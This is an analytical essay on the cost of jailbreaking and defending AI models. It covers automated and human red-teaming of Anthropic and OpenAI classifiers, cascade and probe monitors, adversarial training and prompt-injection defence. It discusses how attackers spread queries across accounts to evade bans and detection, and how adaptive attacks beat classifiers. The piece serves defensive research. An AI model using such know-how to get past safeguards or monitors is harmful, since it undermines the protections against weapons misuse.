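An ordinary customer who sent 660,000 queries would be very conspicuous. Spread over a week, that averages more than one query a second. UK AISI ran the attack from accounts exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

Suppose that the classifiers flag half of the queries, the provider closes an account after 100 flags, and each replacement account costs $5. The attacker would go through 3,300 accounts and spend $16,500 on them, fifty times the published bill. A provider that checks identities or payment details could make each account much more expensive, while one that rarely acts on flags would add almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

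An attacker with plenty of accounts still has to keep anyone from noticing the pattern across its queries. If each of the 330,000 flagged queries independently had a one in 100,000 chance (again assumed) of prompting an investigation that exposed the attack, the attack would escape notice about 4% of the time. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't detect such a pattern, so the institute recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI can already do some of this for GPT-5.6. It can send accounts that pass a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, and can then restrict or ban them. Companies that build products on its models can also attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other users.

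Human attackers seem to need fewer queries than automated ones. In the bounty results that Cunningham and colleagues published, red-teamers sent about 174,000 queries to an older Anthropic defence for each attack that met the strictest standard, roughly a quarter of what the automated attack used. The setups differed, so the ratio is very rough, but it fits the idea that automation saves labour but requires more queries. The extra queries cost little to send, but they give the defender more chances to notice the attack.

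### Why $330 and $14,200 can both be right

FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about 43 times what the institute spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers. The institute attacked earlier systems, and for GPT-5 it attacked the input classifier, only one layer of the defence. Both companies had seen the institute's results and added more safeguards before FAR.AI ran its tests.

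The attacks also had little in common, since FAR.AI's were static and the institute's was adaptive. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that this difference matters a lot on newer systems. Its automated tests covered 7,826 harmful requests with four families of attack, and both models resisted most of the hundreds of thousands of attempts. Static disguises failed almost completely, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for these models with static attacks is therefore unsurprising.

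FAR.AI's lower bound corresponds to about 333 candidates, or some 34,000 queries if the attacker runs the full test of 103 requests on each. The institute's search used about 19 times as many queries but cost a small fraction as much. Its queries were probably cheap because a blocked request produces no long answer to pay for. An attacker would prefer the institute's kind of search to save money, but might prefer FAR.AI's to reduce the risk of getting caught.

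The studies also define success differently. FAR.AI required a jailbreak to work on 75% of requests, while UK AISI scored each answer on whether it contained specific technical details. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the automated attack alone raised the average score from zero to 25.5%, and basic improvements to the prompts raised it to 68%. Against GPT-5's input classifier, the average was 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its own bounty programme. But a score for details can't be converted into a share of requests answered, so these results don't show whether the attack would pass FAR.AI's test.

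Taking the best of 50 tries at each question raised the scores further, to 80.4% for Anthropic's system with the improved prompts and 94.3% for GPT-5. This shifts some of the effort from finding the jailbreak to using it, because each question takes up to 50 queries and the attacker has to recognise the best answer.

### AI agents as red-teamers

An AI agent could in principle do more of the expert's job than a fixed search program, because it could choose an approach, read the replies, write new code and try something else. Published tests of such agents seldom give both a cost and a success rate. The rewriting attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran is at the cheap end, at half a cent or less per request, but they ran it only against small open-weight models.

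The largest published effort is OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, which combined several kinds of search with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost over $700,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this effort on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in the first campaign and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

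An attacker wouldn't need to spend close to $700,000 for a similar result, because OpenAI was looking for as many weaknesses as it could find, whereas an attacker can stop at the first one that works. OpenAI's searches also evidently missed some weaknesses, since the institute's experts broke the system in every round. Their extra access helped, but OpenAI's own searches presumably had at least as much. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, using both people and automated methods. OpenAI values the knowledge such testers carry over from one model to the next, which suggests it doesn't yet regard automated search as a full replacement for experienced people.

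Automation clearly removes the repetitive labour of writing variations, sending them, reading the refusals and sorting the results. It can also take over some of the grading. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, three judge models voted on every apparent success, work that would have taken people weeks. At $150 an hour, automating six hours of a seven-hour search would save $900, more than either of the institute's published bills.

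The institute still needed months of skilled work to build its tool, and an agent that sends more queries makes account bans a bigger problem. Judge models also cannot easily assess whether a dangerous answer is correct, so an attacker who wants a working weapon would still have to pay for an expert's opinion or a laboratory test, or risk using wrong instructions.

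## Classifiers on every exchange

The defence that UK AISI's automated attack beat for about $330 is one of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Between early 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic cut the cost of running these classifiers from about 25% of the cost of running the model to about 1%. It is far less certain how much harder the newer versions are to break.

### Training from written rules

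Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The permitted list is needed to limit over-refusal because it marks where blocking should stop.

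A language model that was not trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and a model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply harmless exchanges to reduce false positives. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real misuse.

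Sharma and colleagues used this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models. The input classifier learns to block openly harmful requests. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code, because the output classifier might not recognise a coded answer. The output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

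The system can't take back text that the user has already seen, so the output classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early. But a single false alarm ends a legitimate answer. To account for both problems, training moves gradually from scoring each token separately to using the highest score so far.

Training a classifier costs money up front, but it lets a smaller model classify the exchanges. Sharma and colleagues also tried instructing a larger general-purpose model on what to flag. All three versions of that approach cost more per exchange and refused more ordinary traffic than the trained classifier.

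### The 2025 starting point

The best-known figures from 2025 describe two different systems. Red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The commonly quoted "over 3,000 hours" matches the low end of that range. About 183 active participants produced 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six. However, the prototype was useless as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

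The 23.7% overhead and the rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons and had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested it with prepared attacks instead of a red-teaming contest. On 5,681 attempts that used techniques left out of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to below 5%. Because these attacks were static, the result shows little about how well the classifiers would stop an attacker who adapts to them. Anthropic counts one universal jailbreak in its early bounty testing, which presumably came from the public demonstration that followed.

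The refusal figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 5,000 conversations. The 0.38-point increase is about 19 extra refusals, and sampling error alone makes anything from 0.2 to 0.6 points plausible. The false-positive rate was higher, at about 1.74%, when Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the contest's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

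The classifiers provided nearly all the protection. In a sample of prompts from the contest, refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. An input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the defenses, so even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail.

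### Judging the answer in context

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a redesign that replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one exchange classifier. They wanted to stop the fragmented requests and coded answers that had got past the separate classifiers. The exchange classifier reads the request, then checks the answer together with the request, in batches, as the answer is generated. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless on its own, but not when the request has used the phrase as a code for chemical reagents.

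The existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier, so no new training method was needed. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, and having it read every answer raised the cost of the defence by 50%.

### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

Most exchanges are obviously harmless, so a cascade can save money by reserving the costly classifier for the doubtful ones. Let x be the cost of running the cheap classifier on an exchange, y the cost of running the better one, and e the share of exchanges that the cheap one escalates. Then

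average cost per exchange = x + ey.

Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage classifier that cost about a third as much to run as the better, second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The average cost was therefore about 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything (33% for the first stage plus 10% for the second).

The first classifier, which uses little compute, can be fairly inaccurate as long as its errors are false alarms. If it flags a harmless exchange, the better classifier checks that exchange and the user normally still gets an answer, but a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the better classifier. The developers therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming.

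The first-stage classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on every exchange. A more selective threshold could save at most the other 23%, so any larger saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

### Reading the model's own activations

A linear probe costs almost nothing because the protected model has already done most of the work. While producing each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which carry information about the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations at one token, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

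z = w·h + b,

and a standard formula converts z into a probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with an open-weight model that has 27 billion parameters. At roughly two operations per parameter, the model uses about 54 billion operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would use about 8 billion, adding about 15% to the computation. A probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations, or about 377,000. The classifier needs some 21,000 times as many, and the probe would add less than a thousandth of 1% to the model's computation.

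Such a simple classifier needed careful training. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the developers averaged scores over 16 tokens. They also changed how much each position in an answer counts. If two answers share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening.

The developers instead weighted each position by e^z, where z is the position's score and e is about 2.718, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe then receives only a small penalty for rating the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

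On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly as well as the high-compute one. It also flagged more legitimate scientific requests.

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to the classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, because the two tend to miss different attacks. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average compute per exchange is about 0.055y, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43y. The system flags 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

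### Four systems compared

The cost column is relative to the previous system, so 100 is the cost of the old pair of classifiers, not of running the model.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
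| Probe with escalation | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The costs agree well with the arithmetic above. Dividing 27.8 by 0.43 and 3.5 by 0.055 gives about 64 in both cases, which should be the cost of running the updated classifier on all traffic. The fall from 150 to 3.5 therefore combines a factor of about 2.3 from a cheaper classifier and better engineering with a factor of about 18 from sending the classifier only 5.5% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated classifier with a threefold saving, which only roughly matches the factor of 2.3.

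Anthropic, the best source on the classifiers' cost relative to the model's, puts the overhead at roughly 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of a model that was a fifth as expensive to run (an assumed figure), if the same share of its traffic needed escalation. The overhead also rises with the share of suspicious traffic. A service for chemists that escalated 22% of exchanges would pay four times as much for classification as one that escalated 5.5%.

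The improvement in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals on a sample of conversations in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the old pair of classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refuses more than the two-stage cascade did.

These rates don't measure how many legitimate requests were blocked, since production traffic presumably includes some real attacks. The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system classifies real traffic in the background. At the ten billion exchanges a year assumed in the worked example, that rate would mean five million flagged requests a year, though this count doesn't measure their value to users.

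### What the red-teaming can show

The counts of serious vulnerabilities (attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions) are very small. The table gives 95% intervals for the underlying rates, calculated as if each query had the same independent chance of producing a discovery.

| System | Discoveries | Queries | Plausible rate per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
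| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe with escalation | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The upper end of the newest system's interval is more than 200 times the lower end, and the interval includes the oldest system's measured rate. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 discoveries would be in the newest. A second discovery would have raised the newest system's rate to 0.0101 per thousand queries, the highest of the three redesigned systems. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was less than half the oldest system's, testers would have needed about 507,000 queries with no more than one discovery. They made 198,000, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

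The case for judging requests and answers together is somewhat stronger, because all three redesigned systems do this. Together they had eight discoveries in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because queries come in long runs from the same people and a few talented red-teamers can account for many of the discoveries.

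No one found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in 198,000 test queries. Four attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions, and at that rate one would expect only about 1.1 universal jailbreaks in that many queries, and none about a third of the time. The two-stage cascade's result is more impressive, because its contest produced no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries. The old rate implied about 3.3, with only about a 4% chance of finding none.

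Yet experts outside the bounty programme broke this system with the help of automated tools. The contest measured how often its participants succeeded under its terms, and a better-equipped attacker could do much better. This seems to me the most important qualification to all the red-teaming results, and more queries from the same participants wouldn't remove it.

Discovery times are also hard to compare. Red-teamers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for the old pair. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Serious vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, but none were universal. The single discovery for the newest system took 30 hours.

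Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as discoveries accumulate. If discovery times averaged 30 hours for every system and followed the usual pattern for random waiting times, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take a little over two hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. A system with only one discovery would therefore probably have a longer minimum, even if it were no harder to break.

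Anthropic also changed the terms partway through, for the two-stage cascade and the newest system. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with the grading criteria, for practice.

Some of these changes should have increased the number of discoveries. Others may have lowered the measured rate, since red-teamers had less reason to report an attack that answered only six questions. They may also have sent more queries for each serious idea because they had free access instead of a limited credit. The net effect is unclear. The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues believe the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them.

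### Costs that the overhead leaves out

Neither paper gives the cost of building the classifiers, including salaries, the computing used to generate the training data, the training itself, and most of the red-teaming. One published cost is the $95,000 Anthropic paid participants in the 2025 contest, or about $20 per estimated hour. That figure excludes the cost of the staff who chose the participants, graded the reports and ran the system.

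*Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors. Assuming they each spent a third of their time on it for a year and earned $500,000 a year, the salaries for the work came to about $4.8 million. In the worked example, where running the model costs one cent per exchange, cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves 0.227 cents per exchange, so the work would pay for itself after about 2.1 billion exchanges. A developer with ten billion exchanges a year would save $22.7 million annually, while one with ten million would save $22,700, too little to justify the expense.

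Some of these costs recur with every new model. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so the developer has to train it again for the next. Someone also has to test the software around the classifiers. In the 2025 contest, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues list reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for this reason, but no estimate of overhead includes the cost of providing it.

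### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage looks for a topic instead of an attack. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether an exchange concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the exchange goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to identify which part of OpenAI's rules applies and to block high-risk answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, which cover all conversations.

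This design probably escalates more harmless traffic. A student's question about cell division should pass Anthropic's probe, but OpenAI's classifier should flag it as biology. The reasoner may also use more compute per exchange than a classifier that only produces a score. OpenAI doesn't publish the overhead, the share of traffic it escalates or the number of exchanges it blocks, so any estimate must rest on assumptions.

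Suppose the topic classifier adds 0.1% to the cost of running the model and the reasoner adds 20% on each exchange it reads. If 5% of traffic reaches the reasoner, the overhead is 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%, close to Anthropic's figure. In a coding product where 30% of exchanges touch on security and so reach the reasoner, the overhead would be 6.1%. Topic filtering therefore adds little cost when the dangerous subject is rare, but much more when it is a routine part of the product's use.

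Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used classifiers that read activations, as Anthropic's probes do. In higher-risk uses, they can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes, so a false alarm at this stage only delays the answer briefly. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model, as Anthropic does with its probes.

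OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitor, which reads both prompts and answers, caught 94.8% of the harmful cases in a deliberately difficult biology test and 80.6% in a cybersecurity test. It caught 87.7% and 74.9% when it read only the prompts, and 89.7% and 79.8% when it read only the answers. If these figures describe the same cases and the misses were independent, the monitor should have missed about 1.3% in biology and 5.1% in cybersecurity when using both, but it missed 5.2% and 19.4%.

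The misses therefore overlap a great deal, and in cybersecurity, combining the two readings improves on the better one by less than one percentage point. In biology, OpenAI tries to reduce such overlap between layers by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

The Astra card does give a partial figure for testing. One portion of the automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about $200,000 at the rental price of $1 an hour assumed earlier. That covers computing by the model under attack, but not by the models that devised the attacks. The card also mentions a "significant compute cost" for a separate monitor, which watches for misconduct by the model itself when it uses tools, but gives no amount for that either.

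Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, give some idea of how well the complete system separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. The Astra card reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. These figures combine the effects of the monitor and the model's own refusals, so they can't show which layer caused the changes.

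SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a later test of biological misuse in which an early version of the model, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them, so the classifiers had made up for a gap in the model's refusal training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version before release that refused every request in the test.

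## Robust training and its price in compute and capability

Classifiers can compensate for a model that is too easy to jailbreak, as they did in SecureBio's pre-release test of an OpenAI model, but they don't change the model itself. Developers also train the model to resist attacks. This mainly requires more compute before release, and it may also weaken the model's reasoning.

### How training makes a model harder to break

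Refusal training costs little, but the model learns mainly from the wordings it sees, and an attacker can search for one it hasn't seen.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for those wordings first. It attacks the current model, adds the attacks to the training data together with the responses the model should have given, updates the model, and then attacks the new version. Mathematically, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

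average over requests x of [maximum over x′ of loss(θ, x′)],

where x′ is an attacked version of x and the loss measures how badly the model responds. Finding the maximum is the attack, and minimising the average is the update. The attack usually costs more, since finding one effective string of text may take thousands of runs of the model, while learning from it takes only a few.

Much of that compute goes to swapping one piece of text for another and testing the result. Training on internal representations avoids this by changing the numbers inside the model directly. Those numbers vary continuously, so ordinary calculus gives the small change that would do the most damage. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) alters the numbers that represent the input, which takes orders of magnitude less compute than searching for text. This made five models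 with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more resistant to text attacks, and they stayed useful. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the method to deeper layers to try to protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even this less compute-intensive attack, run for eight steps on a model's activations, accounts for about two-thirds of the training compute. Their method cuts the compute per training step by 29.6% by generating the attacks on a trimmed copy of the model and training only a small add-on, but it loses some robustness. Because the other third of the compute would remain, making the attack more efficient can reduce the total at most about threefold.

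Developers can also train a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a strong model receives a request and the relevant rules, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The developer then trains the target model to produce the same reasoning from the request alone, so the rules don't have to take up space in every prompt.

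Unlike the other methods, this one uses extra compute when the model answers. If the model writes 50 extra tokens of safety reasoning for every 1,000-token answer (assumed figures), the overhead is 5%, several times that of Anthropic's latest classifiers, but it falls to 0.1% if the model does this in only one exchange in 50. It is unclear how much the extra reasoning helps. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) leaves open whether longer thinking helps a model resist manipulation or a jailbreak steers the reasoning from early on.

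### What the developer pays again for each model

Attack software, test scenarios, written rules and collections of old attacks can be reused from one model to the next, but the training must be repeated for each model. Old attacks also become less useful as models learn to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), training against an attacker that kept learning improved robustness by 17.33% more than training against a static one.

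OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attack model by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, which made it the largest published safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

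GPT-Red can also attack later models, so some of its cost is a one-off. But OpenAI had trained earlier versions of it with increasing amounts of compute over the previous six months and plans to train stronger ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used new robustness training, retested jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new automated attacks. Much of the fixed cost F therefore recurs with every release.

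### Holding attack success at 2%

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much this computing protects two families of open-weight models. Pythia has ten models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models they used had 0.5 to 14 billion.

For six of their seven tasks, Howe and colleagues turned these models into classifiers with two possible answers. The classifiers had to spot spam, judge film reviews, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and compare the lengths of two words. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the seventh task, they tested whether Qwen's chat models would answer harmful questions, but they adversarially trained only the classifiers.

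All three attacks added a short string to the input. One tried random strings, one used the gradient search described earlier, and the third, BEAST, built the string token by token while keeping the most promising versions. The gradient search produced a separate string for each input, so the compute it used is closer to what an attacker needs to get a single answer than to what they need to find a universal jailbreak.

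Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. Gradient search succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on nearly every film review and against the largest on less than 20%, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Adversarial training protected models much more consistently. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%.

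To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing gradient search needed per input to succeed 2% of the time against each saved version of a model. They plotted this against the computing spent on adversarial training up to that point, with both on logarithmic scales. If D is the defender's training compute and A is the attacker's compute per input, a straight line on such a graph means that

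A = k × D^s,

where s is the slope and k sets the height of the line. The slope was below one for every model size, so doubling the training compute forced the attacker to less than double its own.

The paper shows the slopes only as lines on graphs, so suppose s is 0.5. Doubling D then raises A by 41%. The defender needs four times as much training to double the attacker's compute and a hundred times as much to raise it tenfold. With a slope of 0.8, doubling D would raise A by 74%.

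Howe and colleagues describe this as an advantage for the attacker, but a slope compares rates of growth, not total compute. The defender spends D once, while the attacker spends A on every input and, at a 2% success rate, needs about 50 inputs for one success. In one test on spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute (the compute for its initial training on a large body of text) cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of pretraining compute per input, so the training took as much compute as attacking ten inputs. A universal jailbreak would remove much of this benefit, because the attacker would also need to search only once.

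### Why larger models shift the curve

As the models grew, the whole curve moved in the defender's favour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, helps explain why. It measured how much adversarial training was needed to bring the success rate of gradient search on spam below 10%, for models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training, while each step of the attack takes ten times as much. Adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

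The table combines this exponent with the assumed slope of 0.5. The units are arbitrary, and the 10 in the first row is also assumed.

| Defender's training compute | Attacker's compute per input, smaller model | Attacker's compute per input, model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 400 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 200 |

The slope is the same for both models, but the larger one takes five times as much compute to attack at any level of training. If each further tenfold increase in size had the same effect, attacking a model a thousand times larger than the smaller one would take 5,000 units of compute per input when the defender had used 1,600. Defence could therefore eventually require less compute than attack, as Howe and colleagues suggest, even if the slope never reaches one.

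The extrapolation assumes that the shift continues far beyond 12 billion parameters and that attackers keep using the same kind of search. A more efficient attack would lower the curve at every model size. The extrapolation also assumes that the attacker has to search on the large model itself, although attacks found on small models sometimes transfer. And gradient search needs the model's parameters, which someone attacking a hosted model doesn't have.

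Canale's exponent may also be too low. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which probably inflated the compute for small models and made growth with size look slower. The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, but their exponent could be anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87, a range too wide to show whether the original estimate is too low. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49 and have the same problem.

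### Unfamiliar attacks

Defenders can train only on attacks they know about. Howe and colleagues trained models against gradient search, and those models also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

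Training on a weak attack helped little against a strong one. In Canale's reanalysis, training on random strings never brought the success rate of gradient search below 10%, regardless of model size or training length. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. The compute needed to reach the target with this training is therefore unknown, and no amount may be enough.

In a second experiment, Canale gave five chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a hidden trigger that made them give a hostile reply. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When it didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. A hidden trigger is not a jailbreak, but the result shows that fixing a weakness can take far fewer examples when the developer has already found it.

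### Evidence from larger chat models

No one has yet published a full comparison of attack and defence compute for large chat models. Canale reviewed the literature and found no direct measurement of how the effort of keeping a model safe grows with its size, though he listed the study by Howe and colleagues among the closest. In his own work, he studied truthfulness, flattery and similar traits in models with up to 72 billion parameters, after dropping jailbreaks during development.

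In a partial test, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion), the compute needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold for gradient search, but only 2.8-fold for stock disguises and 2.5-fold for rewriting. Gradient search's success rate within ten queries also fell from 99% to 73%, while the other two attacks, which need less compute, still succeeded on 94% and 97% of requests. Size helped most against gradient search, which outsiders are less able to use on a hosted model than the other two attacks.

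Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published results for much larger models, mostly on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker's aim differs from a jailbreaker's, but the training loop is the same. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks. Across six tests with adaptive attacks, the average attack success rate was 42% against Gemini 2.5, compared with 89% against Gemini 2.0.

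Results varied widely around the average. The success rate of an attack that searched through random tokens fell from almost 99% to zero in one test, while that of an attack that used a language model to refine natural-sounding text fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Testing only static attacks would have made the training look much more effective, since the success rate of prompts designed for Gemini 2.0 dropped from 92% to 18%. The number of queries rose in one of the four tests with natural-language attacks and fell in the other three, so the training hindered attackers mainly by making more searches fail.

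OpenAI's results also depend on how familiar the attack is. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which try to override a developer's instructions from within the chat. But Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of indirect injections that were of kinds left out of its training or stronger than those in it. They don't publish a curve of attack compute against defence compute, so the results can't confirm or refute the shift that Howe and colleagues found. Despite this training, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing.

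### The safety tax

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning as the model's performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, or zero if performance hasn't fallen. A model that solved 80% of a set of problems before safety training and 76% after would have a safety tax of four percentage points.

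*Safety Tax* (2025) reports such a loss in models trained to reason at length. Reasoning training had weakened their refusals, and further safety training restored them but lowered accuracy on all three reasoning benchmarks. Training on bare refusals restored more safety than training on a dataset called SafeChain, but lowered accuracy more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss. It cites declines in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and a slight loss that remained after attempts to reduce the tax.

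Other results suggest that "inevitable" is too strong. The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained generally kept or improved their accuracy on clean inputs, though a classifier does one narrow task and so has few other capabilities that training could harm. An adversarially trained version of Gemini 2.5 scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Shi and colleagues say this score matched those of other top models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected.

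Model size may explain part of the difference. In earlier research that Canale reviews, training on human preferences harmed models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. Only one of six runs with Canale's smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, reached the safety target while losing at most two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

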